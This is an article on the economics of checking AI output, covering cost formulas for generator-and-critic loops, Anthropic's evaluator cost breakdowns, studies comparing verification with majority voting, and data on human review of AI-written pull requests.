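If an attempt costs 1, a check costs 0.1 and the generator is right 25% of the time, each right answer costs 1.1/0.25, or 4.4. A stronger model might cost 8 per answer and be right 90% of the time. Without a check, each right answer costs 8/0.9, or 8.9, and the user doesn't know which tenth of the answers is wrong. Running the same check on the stronger model's answers raises the cost per right answer only to 9.0 and shows the user which ones are wrong.

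If building the check costs another 200 and the check is used on $n$ tasks, it adds $200/n$ to the cost of each task. Before that addition, the weaker model with the check saves about 4.5 per right answer compared with the stronger model, so the check recovers its building cost by the 45th task. Over ten tasks, each right answer would cost 24.4, and the stronger model would be much cheaper. Over 1,000 tasks, building the check adds only 0.2 per task.

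Many checks, such as compilers and a project's own tests, already exist. Osmani points out that an agent can quickly write new tests that used to be expensive, and that running them afterwards uses few tokens. The cost of building a test should still include trying it on known answers, because a test that rejects every right answer keeps the loop running until its budget is gone.

### Tasks of different difficulty

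Using average accuracy in the formula underestimates the cost of resampling when accuracy varies between tasks. Suppose the weaker model is right 45% of the time on half the tasks and 5% of the time on the other half. Its average accuracy is still 25%, for which the formula gives a cost of 4.4 per right answer. But a right answer costs 2.4 on the easier tasks and 22 on the harder ones, an average of 12.2. On a task the model can't solve, the loop never ends unless the harness limits the number of attempts.

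The harness can limit this cost by checking every answer and switching to the stronger model after rejecting three from the weaker one. The average cost then falls to 7.2, assuming the stronger model is right 90% of the time on both kinds of task. Using the stronger model from the start costs 9.0. Switching doesn't require identifying the hard tasks in advance, but it does require a reliable check, because a rejection is the only sign that the weaker model has failed.

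### False acceptances and delay

If the check accepts some wrong answers, the cost has to include the harm they do. Let $t$ be the true acceptance rate, $f$ the false acceptance rate and $h$ the harm from each wrong answer accepted. Then

$$\text{cost per right answer} = \frac{g+v+(1-p)\,f\,h}{p\,t}$$

With $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$, the weaker model's cost becomes $4.9 + 0.33h$. The stronger model without a check costs $8.9 + 0.11h$. Its harm term is smaller because 90% of its answers are right, compared with 75% of the weaker model's answers that the check accepts. The two costs are equal when $h$ is 18, so the weaker model with the check is cheaper only if a wrong answer does less harm than that.

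Checking and retrying also take time. Suppose an attempt takes one minute and a check six seconds. With a sound and complete check, the weaker model takes 4.4 minutes on average, but one task in ten is still unsolved after eight attempts, or 8.8 minutes. The harness could instead draw eight answers at once and check them in parallel. This would take just over a minute and give a 90% chance of at least one right answer, but every task would use eight attempts and eight checks, twice the average for sequential attempts. A revision loop can't save time this way because each attempt depends on the previous one.

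Osmani warns that agents run slow tests less often and after larger batches of changes, which makes it harder to find the change that caused a failure.

### The cost of Anthropic's evaluator

The Anthropic engineer who gave a critic a browser published the costs of the whole system in March 2026, in *Harness design for long-running application development*. A planner expanded a short request into a full specification, a generator built the application, and an evaluator operated the running program as a user would. The engineer first compared this system with a single agent, both using Claude Opus 4.5. The request was for a program for making retro video games:

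| System | Time | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 20 minutes | $9 | Game characters did not respond to input |
| Planner, generator and evaluator | 6 hours | $200 | Playable game with some faults |

The full system cost over 20 times as much as the single agent, but checking didn't necessarily account for most of that. The planner had turned one sentence into 16 features, so the system also built a much larger program. The single agent cost $9 but did not produce a working game.

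A later run with Opus 4.6 gives the cost of each stage. This time the request was for a music production program, and the evaluator tested the application only after each complete round of building:

| Stage | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 5 minutes | $0.46 |
| First build | 2 hours 7 minutes | $71.08 |
| First evaluation | 9 minutes | $3.24 |
| Second build | 1 hour 2 minutes | $36.89 |
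| Second evaluation | 7 minutes | $3.09 |
| Third build | 11 minutes | $5.88 |
| Third evaluation | 10 minutes | $4.06 |

The three evaluations cost $10.39, or 8% of the $124.70 total. The two rounds of building that followed a rejection cost $42.77, about four times as much. Most of a critic's cost in a revision loop may therefore come from acting on its findings, and that money is wasted if the findings are wrong. Here they seem to have been right. The evaluator found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, although the specification required it, and later that the record button didn't capture sound.

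With Opus 4.5, the evaluator had caught significant faults throughout the build. With Opus 4.6, the engineer at Anthropic found that it had become unnecessary overhead on tasks the generator handled reliably alone, though it still helped with the hardest parts. The cost model also implies that a check is less useful when the generator is more reliable. If the generator is right with probability $p$ and a wrong answer does harm $h$, a sound and complete check with cost $v$ is worth running when $(1-p)h > v$. For a check with cost 0.1, the harm must exceed 0.2 if the generator is right half the time, and 10 if it is right 99% of the time.

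A developer should reconsider each check when the model changes. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (2026) argues that harnesses in general encode assumptions about what a model can't do, and that those assumptions become outdated. One engineer tried removing many parts of a harness at once but couldn't tell which ones mattered, so switched to removing one at a time.

All this comes from an engineer's account of individual runs, not a controlled trial. The engineer judged the results personally, and the two runs above differed in model, harness and task. The costs also leave out the several rounds of reading logs and rewriting prompts needed before the evaluator's grades seemed reasonable. In separate web page design experiments, which ran for 5 to 15 rounds and up to four hours, the engineer often preferred a version from the middle of the run to the last one, so some of the later rounds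 were evidently not worth paying for.

### A gain of up to 10 points

Anthropic has also published a figure for the benefit of a separate grader. In November 2026, Osmani wrote that Claude's success rate in internal tests of generating structured files was up to 10 points higher when such a grader scored its work against a rubric than with an ordinary prompting loop. The gains were largest on the hardest tasks.

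Osmani links to Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents*, the April 2026 post that launched the product. That post gives the same figure but credits it to Managed Agents as a whole, which includes a harness and the infrastructure to run agents. It also describes Claude as evaluating its own work and does not mention a separate grader. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), posted in May, credits the gain to a feature called "outcomes", in which a grader with its own context window judges the work and tells the agent what to change. It also reports gains of 8.4% on Word documents and 10.1% on PowerPoint presentations.

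The posts may all describe the same tests, with the later ones more specific about what caused the gain. None of them gives the number of tasks, the method or the added cost, and "up to" means that 10 points was the largest gain. The figure is therefore weak evidence about what a separate grader adds, and a developer can't use it to decide whether one is worth paying for.

### More answers or more checking?

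A comparison between a generator alone and the same generator with a critic is unfair if the critic's work is free. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, gave both the same computing budget. Without a critic, the model wrote many solutions and submitted the most common final answer. With a critic, it wrote fewer solutions, a model judged each one several times in writing, and the harness submitted the solution with the highest average score. They measured the cost as

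$$C = S(1+\lambda V)$$

where $S$ is the number of solutions, $V$ the number of times the critic judges each solution, and $\lambda$ the length of a judgement relative to a solution. Their trained critics wrote judgements up to twice as long as the solutions, so $\lambda$ was 2. If such a critic judges each solution 32 times, a checked solution costs as much as 65 unchecked ones.

With Llama 3.1 8B on competition mathematics, the critic needed eight times as much total computation as majority voting to match it, and 128 times as much to beat voting's best result by 3.8%. The critic seemed efficient when the team counted only solutions, because it matched voting with a quarter as many. The reasoning model QwQ-32B showed the same pattern on a harder set of problems, where the critic needed four times as much computation to match voting and 16 times as much for a gain of 2.5%.

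When the compute budget is small, generating more solutions helps more than checking them, because a critic can't choose a right answer that the generator hasn't produced. Voting stopped improving at around 128 solutions, and beyond that only the critic could use more compute to improve results. The critic helped most on hard problems, with a relative improvement of up to 30%, probably because the right answer there is often in the minority. Singhi and colleagues estimate that the best number of solutions grows as $C^{0.57}$ and the best number of judgements per solution as $C^{0.39}$, where $C$ is the compute budget. By this estimate, the best use of ten times the compute is to generate about 3.7 times as many solutions and judge each one about 2.5 times as often.

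These results apply to critics that are about as expensive as the generator. In the worked example, however, a check costs a tenth as much as an attempt, so checking every answer adds only 10% to the cost. Voting also requires final answers that software can match, such as numbers, because two correct programs or reports are rarely identical.

A model can also check solutions with little computation if it gives only a score. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to score solutions written by a model with 32 billion. For 32 solutions to a problem from AIME 2025, a difficult school mathematics competition, scoring took 2% as much computation as generation. When a larger critic wrote out one judgement of each solution, the judgements took over 50% more computation than the solutions.

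The scores weren't reliable enough to use alone. Submitting the solution with the highest score gave 60.8% accuracy, compared with 66.6% for majority voting. Adding up the scores of all solutions with the same final answer, then submitting the answer with the highest total, gave 68.8%. For example, if three solutions that give 12 score 0.3 each and two that give 15 score 0.6 each, the totals are 0.9 and 1.2, so the harness submits 15 even though fewer solutions support it. Adding up the scores also makes it harder for a single wrong solution with a very high score to determine the answer.

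When both methods had about 14 minutes per problem, combining scores with voting was 15.3% more accurate than the critic that wrote out its judgements. With more than 22.5 minutes, the written judgements did better. These results are from AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems, so the smaller differences may not hold on other problems.

The same study timed the work on one graphics processor. Generating four solutions at once took 288 seconds, compared with 273 seconds for a single solution, but generating 32 took 1,434 seconds. Parallel attempts therefore add little time only while the hardware has spare capacity. Scoring all 32 solutions took less than two seconds, while writing two judgements of each took almost an hour.

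Later work also finds that checking everything is often wasteful. In *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026), a system that called its critic on every intermediate step used 64 calls per problem and reached 45.0% accuracy. A version that filtered the steps first and chose which ones to check used 54 calls and reached 51.8%. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) found that checking only selected answers used less compute than checking all of them and changed fewer right answers to wrong ones. But on school mathematics, allowing a longer first attempt gave about the same accuracy with fewer tokens. A developer considering a model critic should therefore first try giving the generator the compute that the critic would use.

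How the critic uses its token budget also matters. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) compares repeated votes on a whole solution with a method that proposes specific errors and then votes on whether each one is real. With one kind of mistake held to a fixed limit, the second method made no more of the other kind than the first at any token budget tested.

### A generator and critic for scientific code

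Majority voting doesn't suit code, so Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalability of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems for Scientific Code Generation*, tested whether a critic could replace expensive reasoning. They used SciCode, a benchmark of programming problems from the natural sciences that are divided into smaller subproblems. DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, wrote the code. If the code failed, the same model explained the likely error and tried again. The comparison was with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, working alone:

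| System | Subproblems solved | Whole problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 25.3% | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with a critic, 1 round | 28.5% | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with a critic, 4 rounds | 32.6% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 31.6% | 4.6% |

Wang and colleagues report that the loop reduced token costs by 75% compared with R1, counting both the code and the critiques. Its accuracy was about the same as R1's, with roughly three more subproblems and one more whole problem solved. Four rounds with a critic also raised R1's subproblem score from 50% to 56% on the smaller validation set.

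The saving may depend on help that R1 did not have. The loop used a code interpreter to check whether each program had failed, and the paper doesn't make clear whether this involved the benchmark's own tests. If it did, the loop had several attempts and a reliable signal to stop, while R1 had only one attempt. A user with a new scientific problem would have no such tests. Adding an agent to write tests lowered the score on the validation set from 62% to 54%, because most of the expected values in those tests were wrong.

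The loop takes time as well as tokens, because each critique has to wait for the previous program. Wang and colleagues list this delay as a limitation for uses that need a quick response. They do count the critic's tokens, whereas the EXECCRITIC experiments did not test whether the extra computation would have been more useful elsewhere.

### Human review

When a person does the checking, $v$ can be far larger than $g$. Suppose an attempt costs 1 and a careful human review costs 20. If people review every answer from a generator with 25% accuracy, each right answer costs 84 on average, of which 80 is for review. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper about discovery with AI, describes the general case. When verification costs much more than generation, the rate of discovery depends mainly on how many candidates can be verified, so cheaper generation barely helps.

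A cheap automatic check can save most of this cost even if it makes mistakes. If the check costs 0.1, accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and people review only what it accepts, the cost of a right answer falls from 84 to 32. Using the stronger model with human review alone costs 31. A more accurate generator is therefore more worth paying for when reviewers are expensive, because they spend less time on wrong answers. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) studies a related method, in which a cheap score ranks the candidates and the harness repeatedly chooses between running another check and generating more candidates.

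One company's records show what can happen when code becomes cheap to write and review does not. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company had set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer with AI. Output per active developer did double within ten months. The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose only to 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. Review changed as follows:

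| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an automatic reviewer | 19% | 84% |

Reviewers each commented on about as many pull requests as before, around three a month for the median reviewer, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Most of the added work was therefore either approved without comment or not reviewed by a human. Pull requests labelled as AI-written also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They got slightly more comments but needed no more rounds of revision, which suggests that the extra time was spent waiting for reviewers rather than reworking the code.

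The thinner review did not obviously lower quality. Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues note that these measures miss many defects and problems that appear only over time. Developers chose when and how much to use AI, and the company paid for unlimited use, so other companies may see different results.

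Open-source projects show a weaker version of the same trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 AI organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with traces. That gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few very active contributors may account for it. For contributors who operate fleets of agents, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

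Someone may still have to check an automatic reviewer's comments. In a survey of developers, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 89% check whether the comments AI posts on pull requests are valid. A critic that raises many false alarms can therefore take up the time it was meant to save reviewers.

He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for review as well as output, and decide in advance which changes can be merged without human review. Comparing $(1-p)h$ with $v$ can help with that decision. A wrong correction to a help page does little harm, so checking it may not justify a reviewer's time, while a change to how a program handles payments can justify a careful review even if the generator is nearly always right.
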